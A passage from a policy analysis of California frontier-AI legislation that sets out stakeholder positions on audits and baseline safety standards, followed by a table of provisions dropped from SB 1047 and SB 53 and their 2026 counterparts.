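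The industry will probably repeat its earlier arguments to legislators in January. TechNet opposed SB 813 even though the framework was voluntary, warning that Ohio and Connecticut were considering their own versions and that companies could face incompatible sets of best practices. This objection would be stronger against mandatory standards, which companies can't ignore. California could reduce the problem by accepting Illinois audits that cover the same requirements. SB 813 already directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable.

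OpenAI is more supportive. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it backed government testing before release and support for independent assessments. It also wanted "harmonized frameworks", so it may resist rules that apply only in California. Supporting assessments in general is also easier than accepting a particular auditor with access to unreleased models.

Other skeptics, such as AEI, prefer transparency rules because the technology changes so fast. Baseline standards could become outdated unless legislators let an agency revise them. The strictest state proposals in the CSIS study failed, which is also a reason to expect legislators to weaken baseline standards. However, that study ended in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, and several people who had resisted strict rules changed their positions after the intrusion.

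Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worries that private auditors will have too much power. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal law, argued that government examiners should test models and inspect companies from the outset. Private organizations could help, but only the government could impose binding consequences, and it would have emergency powers subject to prompt court review. This division of work would keep verification organizations from approving their own standards. But hiring enough government experts is difficult, which is why California turned to private organizations.

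### The dropped provisions and their 2026 counterparts

The table lists the main provisions California lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 or when legislators narrowed SB 53 in 2025. "Proposed" refers to the November recommendations unless the table names another source.

| Provision | Lost in | Closest counterpart in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audits | 2024 and 2025 | Audits in Illinois from 2028; outside testing in California | Law in Illinois; proposed in California |
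| Ability to shut down a model promptly | 2024 | Verified shutdown plans and state power to order a shutdown | Proposed |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | 2024 | Baseline safety standards, which could include a similar ban | Proposed |
| State power to recover damages for unsafe conduct | 2024 | None | No change |
| Reports of incidents that raised the risk of critical harm | 2024 | Wider definition of reportable incidents | Proposed |
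| Reports of stolen model weights before anyone is hurt | 2024 and 2025 | None specifically; a wider definition could include them | Uncertain |
| Reports when a model first crosses a danger threshold | 2025 | New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would require reports when risks rise significantly | Proposed in New York |
| Public assessments of risk from internal use | 2025 | More openness about automated AI research | Proposed, and narrower |
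| Full duties for companies with $100 million to $500 million in revenue | 2025 | Baseline standards for all AI companies | Proposed |
| $10 million maximum fine | 2025 | None | No change |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | 2025 | AB 1405 protects some reports by employees of registered auditors | Law, but much narrower |
| Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers | 2025 | None | No change |
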